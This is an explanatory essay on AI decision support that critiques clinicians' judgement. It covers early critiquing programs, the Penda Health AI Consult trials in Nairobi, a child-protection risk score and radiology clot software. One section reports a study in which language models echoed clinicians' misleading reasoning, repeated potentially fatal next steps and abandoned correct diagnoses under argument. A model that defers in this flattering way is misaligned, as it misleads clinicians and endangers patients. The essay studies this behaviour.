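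For the woman with chest pain, an assistant would put embolism at the top of a list. An opponent would wait until the doctor had settled on pneumonia and then show the case against it. For example, her oxygen level might be lower than such a faint shadow would explain, and there might be nothing in the notes about recent travel or the state of her legs. Pneumonia could still be right, but the doctor would have specific reasons to go back to the bedside.

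The best argument for this approach starts from the claim, made in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025), that most diagnostic errors come from faulty judgement, not missing knowledge. The two most common causes are anchoring on a first impression and premature closure, or settling on an answer before considering all the evidence. Both seem to be more common among experts. A doctor who makes either mistake may already know enough to correct it, and may need only a good reason to reopen the case. Software that supplies a finished answer gives the doctor something to accept or reject. Sokol and colleagues argue that such answers compete with doctors' judgement instead of supporting it.

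### From critiquing programs to provocateurs

The idea of a machine that responds to a doctor's own plan is more than 40 years old. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, described ATTENDING, a program that critiqued plans for anaesthesia. The doctor entered a proposed plan and details of the patient and the operation, and the program wrote a discussion of the plan's risks and any reasonable alternatives.

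Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care*, give an example. A man with severe asthma needs an operation and may have lost a lot of fluid, and his doctor proposes to anesthetize him with thiopental. ATTENDING's critique lists the risks that thiopental could narrow his airways and lower his blood pressure. It suggests ketamine as an alternative, because ketamine supports blood pressure and widens the airways, but leaves the choice to the doctor.

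ATTENDING stored the options as a network. Each link was an action, such as giving a particular drug, and had a list of possible risks. A path through the network was a complete plan. The program traced the doctor's path, searched for other paths that might carry less risk for that patient, and assembled its critique from prepared words and phrases.

Miller argued that programs which imitate a doctor's decision-making end up telling doctors how to practise, and that a critique would avoid some of the social and legal problems this causes. This concerned him more than making doctors think harder. Rennels and Miller expected critiques to be most useful in fields such as anaesthesia, where reasonable doctors often choose differently. Residents used ATTENDING experimentally in their training, but it remained a research prototype. Also in 1983, Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted an advice-giving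 program to critique the user's plan.

VQ-ATTENDING, a related program for patients on ventilators, worked out the goals of treatment and then judged the doctor's settings against them. Rennels and Miller asked what such a program should do if the doctor has different goals, and suggested that it could critique the goals as well. Any program that challenges a doctor's judgement faces this problem. A doctor who wants to keep a dying patient comfortable will disagree with software designed to prolong life, even if both are right about the diagnosis.

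More recent proposals go further in trying to change how people think. With the computer scientist Tim Miller's "evaluative AI", the user puts forward hypotheses and the machine shows the evidence for and against each one. The machine gives no recommendation to defer to, although a long list of evidence on one side could have much the same effect as one. Cabitza, whose team proposed the measures of technology dominance, favours deliberate friction, which is similar to cognitive forcing.

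In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sarkar calls for AI to act as a "provocateur". It would ask about weak points in a report's argument, its assumptions and other possible views, rather than write the report. Sarkar writes about office and academic work, where many questions have no single right answer. In medicine, a question such as whether a patient has a clot usually does have one, so researchers can test whether provocation leads to better answers.

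Ethicists have asked what a doctor should do when a machine disagrees with them. One proposal would let a machine give the second opinion instead of a colleague, but require the doctor to consult another person if the machine disagreed. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, this rule would send 30 cases to a colleague and miss the 10 that the doctor and the machine both get wrong.

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a bioethics article, criticises the picture of humans and machines as competitors, which it traces partly to the many studies that test whether machines outperform doctors. It proposes that patients act as co-reasoners who help interpret the machine's output. This has a practical benefit, because the patient often knows the fact that would settle the dispute. The woman with chest pain, for example, knows about her long flight, which the doctor is unaware of and the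 software has no record of.

### When a challenge deserves an answer

The second-look rule can help to show what makes an opponent worth having. Suppose the clinician and the machine disagree on a yes-or-no question, and p is the chance that the machine is right. A clinician who picks the likelier answer without looking again has a chance of error, e, equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. With the same costs as before, but a second look that removes a share r of the errors instead of always half, looking again is worthwhile if

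10 × e × r > c

If r = ½ and c = 1, e must be more than 20%, so a second look is worthwhile only when the machine is right in between 20% and 80% of disagreements. The clinician does better to ignore the machine below that range and to defer to it above.

Some machines may already be too strong by this standard. By the earlier estimate, in typical cases where either Microsoft's diagnostic system or the physician is right, but not both, the system would be right about 82% of the time, which is just above the range.

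The range is wider when clinicians can check the machine's reasons. If those reasons point the clinician to decisive evidence, a second look might remove three-quarters of the errors instead of half. The range would then run from 13% to 87%, which includes Microsoft's system.

The machine also has to reach its view independently. The clinician's first answer is wrong in 30 of the 100 cases, and an independent machine disagrees with 20 of those wrong answers. Suppose the machine instead sees the clinician's answer first and adopts it in half the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed.

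| | Independent machine | Machine that echoes the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 30 | 15 |
| Clinician's errors that it challenges | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Chance that both are wrong when they agree | 14% (10/70) | 24% (20/85) |

The echo halves the number of errors the machine challenges and makes its agreement less reliable. At 24%, a second look would save 1.18 units and use up 1, so it would be worthwhile even when the clinician and the machine agree. But a clinician who thinks the machine is independent will expect to save only 0.71 units and will not look again.

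### A trial of a system that critiques

The closest clinical test of the idea is a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a structured discussion partner. The physician and the system each analysed the case. The system then listed the possible diagnoses in a table, showing who had proposed each one and summarising the evidence for and against it. The physician could question the system before giving a final answer.

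The analysis covered 70 US physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, who worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. The 27 physicians in the machine-first group saw the system's analysis before answering. The 43 in the clinician-first group first answered using conventional resources such as medical websites, and could then revise their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician-first group, before seeing the system's analysis | 75% |
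| Clinician-first group, final answers | 82% |
| Machine-first group, final answers | 85% |
| System alone | 87% |

Both groups scored significantly higher than physicians using conventional resources. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, which is consistent with the Milan experiment, where order made little difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, the machine-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These results don't support the idea that a machine acting as an opponent should withhold its judgement until the clinician has committed to an answer.

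In the clinician-first group, scores on these actionable decisions rose in 52 of the 146 cases after the physician consulted the system, and fell in 12. Each case was worth four points. The rises were also larger on average, totalling 102 points against 13 for the falls. In 13 cases the score rose by three or four points, which suggests that the physician's first approach had been wrong and that they changed it.

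Copying could have produced these gains, so they do not show that physicians reconsidered the cases. The clinician-first group's average rose by about 7 points, and the system alone scored 12 points above the group's starting level. If physicians had replaced their own answers with the system's in slightly more than half of the cases, without rereading any of them, they would have improved by about as much. Of the 43 physicians, 14 typed nothing beyond the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed something afterwards. They may have gone back to the vignette or copied from the screen.

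Like Goh and colleagues' 2025 trial, this one also lacked both planted errors and a group that answered twice without the machine.

It is also unclear whether the critique improved physicians' scores. Physicians in the machine-first group could skip the table that compared the two analyses, and they scored at least as well as the others. The system failed to show the table in 10% of clinician-first cases.

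Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, because Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial used the same vignettes and found that ordinary access to GPT-4 barely helped. But the trials also differed in other ways. In Everett and colleagues' trial, a facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the whole case, so physicians normally got a full analysis without having to write a good prompt. In that trial, 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one. Adding a group that received the same analysis without critique would separate the effect of being challenged from the effect of getting a good answer.

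The physicians do not seem to have treated the system as an opponent. Those who answered first often thanked it or praised its ideas. In both groups, about 96% said its recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. A good opponent should sometimes reduce that confidence, especially among physicians whose first answers scored 75% on average.

### When the machine echoes the clinician

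The system was also less independent than its designers intended. They had told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but physicians in the clinician-first group pasted both into the same message. The researchers noticed signs of copying and compared 58 analyses from two of the vignettes.

When the system had seen the physician's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% for a comparable physician whose answers it had not seen. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The table could therefore present a physician's mistaken idea as one that the physician and the system had reached independently.

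Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested how general the problem is in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). They gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 versions of eight language models, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When the reasoning included the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. When the reasoning was misleading and left it out, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less often. The misleading reasoning also included some harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal in at least one of 20 runs of each case.

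The researchers then argued with each model, for the right diagnosis if it had chosen the wrong one and for a plausible alternative if it had chosen correctly. The two resulting rates resemble those that Schemmer and colleagues use for people, except that here the machine receives the advice.

| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
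| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o gave way to almost any argument, so a doctor who won a debate with it would learn nothing about the patient. Qwen3 rarely changed its answer, even when the doctor was right. Of these four, GPT-5 without extended reasoning was the best at telling good arguments from bad, but it still abandoned nearly half of its correct diagnoses. The newest models in the study came out in late 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

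For models that readily defer to the clinician, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the machine's diagnoses before telling it the clinician's. But if the clinician sees those diagnoses straight away, the machine may influence the clinician instead. Software could prevent influence in either direction by hiding the machine's diagnoses until the clinician has recorded an answer. This would take none of the clinician's time and would need only a separate request to the model that leaves out the clinician's reasoning.

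A simpler remedy is for clinicians to admit doubt. When the researchers added a statement that the clinician was not confident, GPT-5 without extended reasoning recovered the 10 points of accuracy it had lost to misleading reasoning, and continued to benefit from expert reasoning. But it still repeated many of the most dangerous next steps.

*CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle of independence among AI agents. It describes a system that helps psychiatrists interpret data on patients' sleep, movement and phone use between visits. Separate agents assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep before seeing one another's conclusions, and the system records where they disagree. In a test, 22 clinicians rated it above a single-agent version for giving them grounds to challenge its judgements.

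These ratings do not show that the clinicians made better decisions. The system's balanced accuracy, which averages its success rate across the different outcomes, was 0.673, compared with 0.672 for assuming that each patient's condition had not changed. The system caught 40% of the deteriorations that this assumption missed, so it could provide useful information, but clinicians would need good reasons to accept its judgement over their own.

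### Fatigue, bad arguments and unbeatable machines

Doctors have little time to debate every diagnosis. Sarkar accepts that constant criticism would frustrate users. Some psychiatrists interviewed by Koh and colleagues said they could not read long text during a visit. They wanted the main concerns first, with details available if needed.

Software could limit the burden by challenging clinicians only in the 30 of the 100 cases where it disagrees with them. But clinicians may then take the absence of a challenge as approval, as readers in Taib and colleagues' study may have done with unmarked mammograms.

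A machine can argue persuasively for a wrong diagnosis, so its reasons help only if the clinician can test them against the patient. In Everett's trial, the system described a patient as having a fever, and one physician objected that the vignette did not report one. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold for fever, and the system corrected itself. The physician could catch this mistake because it concerned a number in the case. An argument that mentions only true findings but gives them the wrong importance is much harder to check.

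Some designers might have the machine oppose every diagnosis, as a devil's advocate does. This removes the information that genuine disagreement carries, because the clinician knows the objection would have appeared anyway. It also exposes many correct answers to attack. Suppose the machine argues against the clinician's first answer in all 100 cases, and its arguments change a share a of the 30 wrong answers and a share b of the 70 right ones. Accuracy improves only if

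30a > 70b

The arguments must therefore be more than 2.3 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If the machine argues only when its own judgement differs from the clinician's, it challenges 20 wrong answers and 10 right ones. The clinician then gains as long as the arguments are more than half as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. A critique in the style of ATTENDING also avoids forced opposition, by setting out the advantages and risks of each option.

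The hardest problem is a machine that is nearly always right. Debating every disagreement with it would waste time, and a clinician who often overruled it would probably be harming patients. Clinicians could still usefully contest the few cases in which they have information the machine lacks, such as the swollen leg. Otherwise, the main reason to argue would be to learn.

Programs that play the game of Go have been far stronger than any human player since the late 2010s. Shin and colleagues (2023) used one to grade millions of moves that professionals had made over seven decades. They found that players made better decisions after these programs appeared, and more often made moves nobody had tried before. A machine that people cannot beat may still help them think better. However, the study compared play before and after the programs arrived, so other changes in the game may have contributed.

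This kind of learning is also much easier in Go. Both sides see the whole board, and a player can immediately check any alternative move with the program. A doctor may not learn the true diagnosis for months, if ever, and the record may lack some relevant facts. The players also studied with the programs between games and then competed without them, so their improvement is weak evidence of how people decide with a machine's advice on the screen. In the nearest medical equivalent, doctors would debate past cases with known final diagnoses against the software, then test themselves on new cases without it.

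## Trials in working clinics and agencies

Doctors' own diagnoses also seemed to improve when British hospitals began using a diagnostic computer in the 1970s. A group in Leeds led by F. T. de Dombal built it for sudden abdominal pain, where a junior doctor often has to judge quickly whether a patient needs surgery. The doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and signs, and the program gave the most probable diagnosis, based on how common each disease was and how often earlier patients with that disease had shown the same features.

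*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared a computer program's diagnoses with those of clinicians for 304 patients. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient.

In *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975) followed clinicians who worked alongside a simpler version. The clinicians' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% in five months. They made these diagnoses without the computer's help, so copying cannot explain the rise. But when the researchers withdrew the feedback, accuracy fell back towards its earlier level. Perhaps the clinicians had taken more care while a machine was checking them, and learned little that lasted.

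### Forms, feedback and predictions

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial in eight British hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The trial compared a baseline period with a test period in which doctors had the computer and a structured form for recording each patient's details. The diagnosis made by the first doctor to see the patient, always a junior, matched the hospital's final diagnosis in 45.6% of cases at baseline and 65.3% in the test period.

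Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, so part of the improvement came from doctors committing to a diagnosis more often. But firm wrong diagnoses also fell, from 44.0% to 31.3%, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the improvement. After consultation and further tests, surgical teams also corrected 37.0% of the first doctors' wrong diagnoses, up from 26.9%. The published figures imply that the teams abandoned about 5% of the correct ones at baseline and 6% in the test period, so they had become more selective, not just readier to change their minds.

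Patients seem to have benefited. Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery fell from 313 to 174 a year. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, which could be due to chance. Because the study did not use random assignment, some of these gains could reflect other changes in the hospitals, or the extra care people take when they know they are being studied.

In four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups that received different kinds of support, to find out which part of the package mattered.

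| What the doctors had | Accuracy of the first doctor's diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Neither forms nor computer (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback on their own performance | 68% or more in every hospital |

The form alone raised accuracy by 11 points, more than half of the 19-point gain from the form and computer together. It gave no advice on any patient. It probably made doctors ask questions and examine signs they would otherwise have skipped, so they had more evidence before they decided.

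The computer raised doctors' accuracy by another 8 percentage points, but they could have gained all of that by copying its answers. The program was right in 68.2% of the cases in which doctors used it, and they obtained its output in about three-quarters of the cases where the researchers encouraged them to. If they had adopted its answer whenever they had one, and otherwise done as well as with forms alone, they would have been right in about 65% of cases, almost exactly the observed figure. Adams and colleagues do not say whether the doctors wrote down their own diagnosis before they saw the computer's.

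A later comparison suggests that doctors could get the same benefit without a live prediction. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care in patients with acute abdominal pain?* (De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) covered 12,506 patients at two hospitals. Forms with live computer support worked better than forms alone, but forms with a computer-based teaching package worked at least as well as those with live support. The package did not diagnose individual patients, so any improvement had to come from the doctors' own judgement. However, the hospitals tested the methods in different periods, and the doctors may have differed.

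In the critical review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), Sutton gave much of the credit to structured data collection and some to feedback, and advised researchers to work on those instead of the computer. Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) reported that the original program was right in 48% to 59% of 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, while clinicians were right in 65%. Such a program could still help doctors who knew when to ignore it.

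The benefits also depended on people willing to keep the system running. Adams and colleagues had assistants in several hospitals who helped busy doctors and told them how their patients had fared. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system in 1987, and only two still used it routinely after 12 months.

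### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that also works from what the clinician writes. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. In the first version of the tool, clinicians pressed a button to get feedback from a language model. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

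Penda therefore built a second version that runs in the background. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, GPT-4o checks it. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, and the clinician may open the alert or ignore it. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Like the critiquing programs of the 1980s, this version responds to the clinician's own plan.

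*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, the software made the same checks but did not display them, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

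Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The reductions below are for March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The approximate error rates are calculated from those reductions and the published number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
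|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

The physicians judged only what clinicians had written. A clinician who asked about a cough but did not record the answer could be marked down for a poor history, and the tool prompts clinicians to record such things. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490. Some of the improvement, especially in the history, may therefore be better note-taking. The physicians also had only fair agreement about whether a visit contained an error.

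### Alerts that clinicians left unresolved

After a red alert, a clinician could change the record, which prompted a new check, or leave it unchanged. Penda called a visit "left in red" if the last check on any part of the record was still red. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups were left in red, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly more likely to fix the problem than those who could not.

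Penda then sped up the software, which had been too slow to give feedback in time, and encouraged clinicians to write notes during the visit, because some had been completing them after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Colleagues coached the clinicians, and managers told each one how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which could have been chance, to 12.7%.

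These changes overlapped, so the effect of the coaching alone is unknown. Ranking clinicians on unresolved alerts also gives them a reason to act on alerts that are wrong. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. The alerts were informative, since the raters found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits with an unresolved red alert about the diagnosis and in 20.5% of those that ended in green. Still, the raters considered the diagnosis acceptable in more than half of the red cases.

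A clinician who resolves an alert may be deferring to the tool or reconsidering their own judgement. The time clinicians took gives some support to reconsideration. Their median time with a patient was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was largest in visits with many checks. That link with the number of checks is partly circular, because the tool checks the record again each time a clinician edits it. Still, a clinician who simply accepted each suggestion would probably not need three extra minutes.

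Ignoring an alert could have serious consequences. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had recommended oxygen in several red alerts. This happened in the first weeks, when alerts did not always appear, and the clinician may never have seen them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the software, running hidden from the clinician, had repeatedly flagged that the heart and lungs needed closer examination.

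### Learning before the advice appears

The first check on each part of the record gives the strongest sign that clinicians changed their own judgement, because the software makes it before commenting on that part. The share of visits in which any first check was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study among clinicians with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Penda adjusted the thresholds for red alerts during the first month, but this cannot explain the difference because the same thresholds applied to both groups.

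Part of the fall might have come from early alerts improving later parts of the same visit. For instance, a clinician who responded to an alert about the history might then have prescribed better without learning anything about prescribing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Korom and colleagues found a similar fall in the history checks alone.

It is less clear what the clinicians learned. The software always gave a red alert for missing vital signs, and a clinician could avoid it in future by measuring every patient's temperature and pulse. Learning to do so would be useful, but it is simpler than learning to recognise a disease they used to miss. Clinicians may also have learned which phrases avoided alerts. The averages hide some clinicians who did not engage at all, since those with the most unresolved alerts got worse towards the end.

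The study also did not test whether the improvement would last without the tool. The clinicians studied by Wilson and colleagues lost much of their improvement when the feedback stopped. Penda could test this by hiding the alerts from experienced users for a few weeks while the software kept running its checks. If the rate of first-check alerts returned to 45%, that would mean the clinicians had been responding to supervision more than learning.

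### A randomised trial of patients' outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients at Penda's clinics recovered better when clinical officers had AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomised the 103 clinical officers, giving 52 of them the tool. If they had randomised patients instead, each officer would have treated some patients with the tool and others without it, and could have applied what they learned from it to both groups.

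A panel of family physicians rated the notes of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

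The small difference in favour of the control group reversed when the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and control officers saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is therefore consistent with either a useful benefit or no benefit.

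It also reports how officers handled red alerts. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if it considered every refusal unjustified, it must also have disapproved of the decision in at least 484 cases where officers followed some or all of the advice. The panel must often have thought that following only part of the advice was not enough.

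This looks like automation neglect, and it occurred without the coaching and rankings used in the earlier study. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool did not lead most officers to spend much longer on patients.

### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

Notes and plans can improve while outcomes stay the same, because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many common illnesses clear up by themselves. If a clinician treats a virus wrongly, the physician reading the notes will record an error, but the patient will probably be well within two weeks.

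Failures were also too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. If the tool prevented 13% of treatment failures, in line with its effect on treatment errors in 2025, failures among about 4,650 patients would fall from 93 to 81. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size between two groups. A trial would need roughly 85,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, before allowing for similarities among patients of the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a halving of failures, and they estimate that a trial of hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

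Some good decisions may count against the tool. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients apparently went elsewhere when they did not get the medicine they wanted. An officer who rightly refuses an antibiotic could therefore have more patients return unsatisfied, and some of these visits could count as treatment failures.

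The control group may also have been unusually good. The trial began in largely the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, so some control officers had probably already used AI Consult for more than two months. If they remembered what they had learned from it, the control group was still benefiting from the tool during the trial.

A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever with the tool and 79% without it, and their diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly differ. These comparisons involved too few patients to settle the question. Officers with the tool did spend about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, nearly four times what it cost to run the model.

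### A risk score in child protection

An experiment in US child protection measured what people discussed while they were deciding, which the Kenyan studies did not. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, worked with a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The teams decide which families to investigate, usually about 30%.

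Software scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The software relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, which the workers could also look up. It did not use the new report, so the workers had contextual information that it lacked, and they knew this.

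From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomised households so that teams could see the scores for some families but not others. A family that was reported again kept its original assignment. The trial covered 4,681 children, and teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children in households with available scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six components in advance but not the method of combining them, and most other methods gave similar results.

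The teams achieved this without bringing their decisions closer to the score. They investigated the same share of families as before and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. The main exception was Black children with low scores. Without the tool, teams investigated them far more often than other low-scoring children, but with it the rates were similar. That comparison rests on small groups, some with as few as 23 children.

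Teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate when they saw the score. The researchers assigned households at random, so the two groups should have included equally many children in danger. Yet when teams had seen the score, the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm, and investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they did investigate, up from 6%.

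A study that measured only movement towards the score, like Lee and colleagues' experiment on university admissions, would have missed this influence.

### Words as evidence of attention

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left the team freer to consider what had changed. They looked for signs of this in the notes that one team member typed during each discussion. They used a language-processing program to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tested how well the topics predicted whether the team had seen the score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, with an area under the curve of about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing.

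The researchers then counted two groups of words related to the tool's design.

| Words in the notes | Examples | Change with the score |
|---|---|---|
| All the children, and custody | "siblings", "kids", "custody" | +4.1 percentage points (p = 0.059) |
| Time | "prior", "new", "immediate" | +4.3 percentage points (p = 0.039) |

Teams already used words from each group in roughly 60% to 65% of discussions, so these changes are small. The researchers chose the words to fit their ideas about how the tool might work, and a different list could give a different result.

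Some of the increase may come from notes that simply record the scores. The screen listed a score for every child in the household, and a note that the older child scored 12 and the younger 9 would count as attention to all the children. Unless the researchers removed such phrases first, the count could rise even if the team discussed the siblings no more than before. This objection is weaker for the words about custody and time, which a list of scores would not normally contain.

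A note shows that a fact came up in the discussion, whereas eye movements show only that someone looked at it. But the typist leaves out whatever seems unimportant, and a word can appear without much thought behind it. "Prior" might introduce a careful comparison between an old injury and a new one, or just a copied list of earlier reports. To get closer to what the researchers want to measure, readers who did not know which teams had the score could judge whether each note connects the new report to the family's past.

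Other results fit the researchers' explanation better than the word counts do. Almost all of the fall in harm was in difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained "unclear" or a question mark, or where the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Discussions did not become noticeably longer overall, so any change was in what the teams discussed. The researchers cannot rule out that seeing any score, high or low, simply reminded teams to consider the family's history.

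The INSEAD working paper described earlier found the opposite among radiologists, who used the clinical history less when they saw the machine's predictions. The division of work may explain the difference. The X-ray software interpreted the same image as the radiologist, and its answer competed with theirs. The child protection score took over a task that the workers found laborious, but it did not assess the new report, which they still had to judge themselves.

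The Colorado teams showed little sign of lasting learning. The reduction in harm was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, and workers said they had not consciously changed how they handled families without a score. But the same teams handled both groups of families, so anything they learned from the scores could also have helped the control group and made the tool look less useful than it was.

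## Records and observation of systems in daily use

The trials in Kenya and Colorado lasted months, whereas hospital records can cover years of ordinary use. But these records seldom contain a diagnosis independent of the clinician's own. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used such records to follow radiologists at a large US health system as it introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, the lung clot in the chest pain example.

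The records run from 2012 to 2024 and cover 117,063 scans that doctors ordered for a suspected clot, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. Eight sites adopted the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert, with a preview of the suspicious image and a heatmap. When it detects none, it displays a grey mark and the scan keeps its place in the queue.

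Radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative readings and 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative readings more readily, but the counts suggest a simpler explanation. The table shows these counts per 10,000 scans, based on the 53,880 scans for which the software's reading is available.

| | Software finds a clot | Software finds no clot |
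|---|---|---|
| Radiologist finds a clot | 892 | 157 |
| Radiologist finds no clot | 174 | 8,777 |

The disagreements were split almost evenly, with 157 on negative readings and 174 on positive ones. The percentages differ mainly because most patients have no clot, so negative readings far outnumber positive ones. Two readers who never saw each other's answers would produce a similar gap. If each detected 90% of clots and correctly cleared 98% of scans without one, and one patient in ten had a clot, the second reader would agree with 97% of the first reader's negatives but only 75% of the positives. The figures therefore cannot confirm the laboratory finding that readers are more easily misled when a machine misses something than when it raises a false alarm.

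For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of scans were already open when the software's alert arrived. The radiologist may therefore have begun to form a view before seeing the software's judgement, although the design suggests that the software's judgement comes first.

### Learning or deference

Radiologists rejected about 30% of positive readings in the first year. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off.

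The radiologists may have learned from later tests that the software was usually right, and stopped rejecting good alerts. They may also have grown used to the alerts and accepted them with less checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both possibilities, and add that fear of liability for a missed clot could lead radiologists to accept more alerts.

The rejection rate cannot show whether clinicians are learning or deferring. Suppose, for example, that 80 of every 100 alerts mark a real clot and 20 are false alarms.

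| | False alarms rejected (of 20) | Real clots rejected (of 80) | Total rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 15 | 15 | 30 | 80 |
| Later, if radiologists learned | 12 | 0 | 12 | 92 |
| Later, if they deferred more | 6 | 6 | 12 | 80 |

The rejection rate falls to 12% either way. If radiologists deferred more, their overall accuracy would not fall, because most alerts are right. But they would accept 14 false alarms instead of 5, and those patients could receive unnecessary blood thinners.

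Specialists could separate the two explanations by reading a random sample of scans from each year without seeing the software's output or the original report. The sample would have to include scans where radiologists accepted an alert, because deference would appear as a growing number of false alarms among them. Scans from before the rollout would show whether radiologists' own accuracy had changed for other reasons.

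Some of the fall may have nothing to do with how radiologists treated the alerts. The developer improved the interface during these years, new sites joined, and some radiologists left while others started. If the developer also reduced the number of false alarms, radiologists would have rejected fewer alerts without changing their behaviour. Comparing the same radiologists at the same site over time would control for changes in staff and sites, but not for changes in the software.

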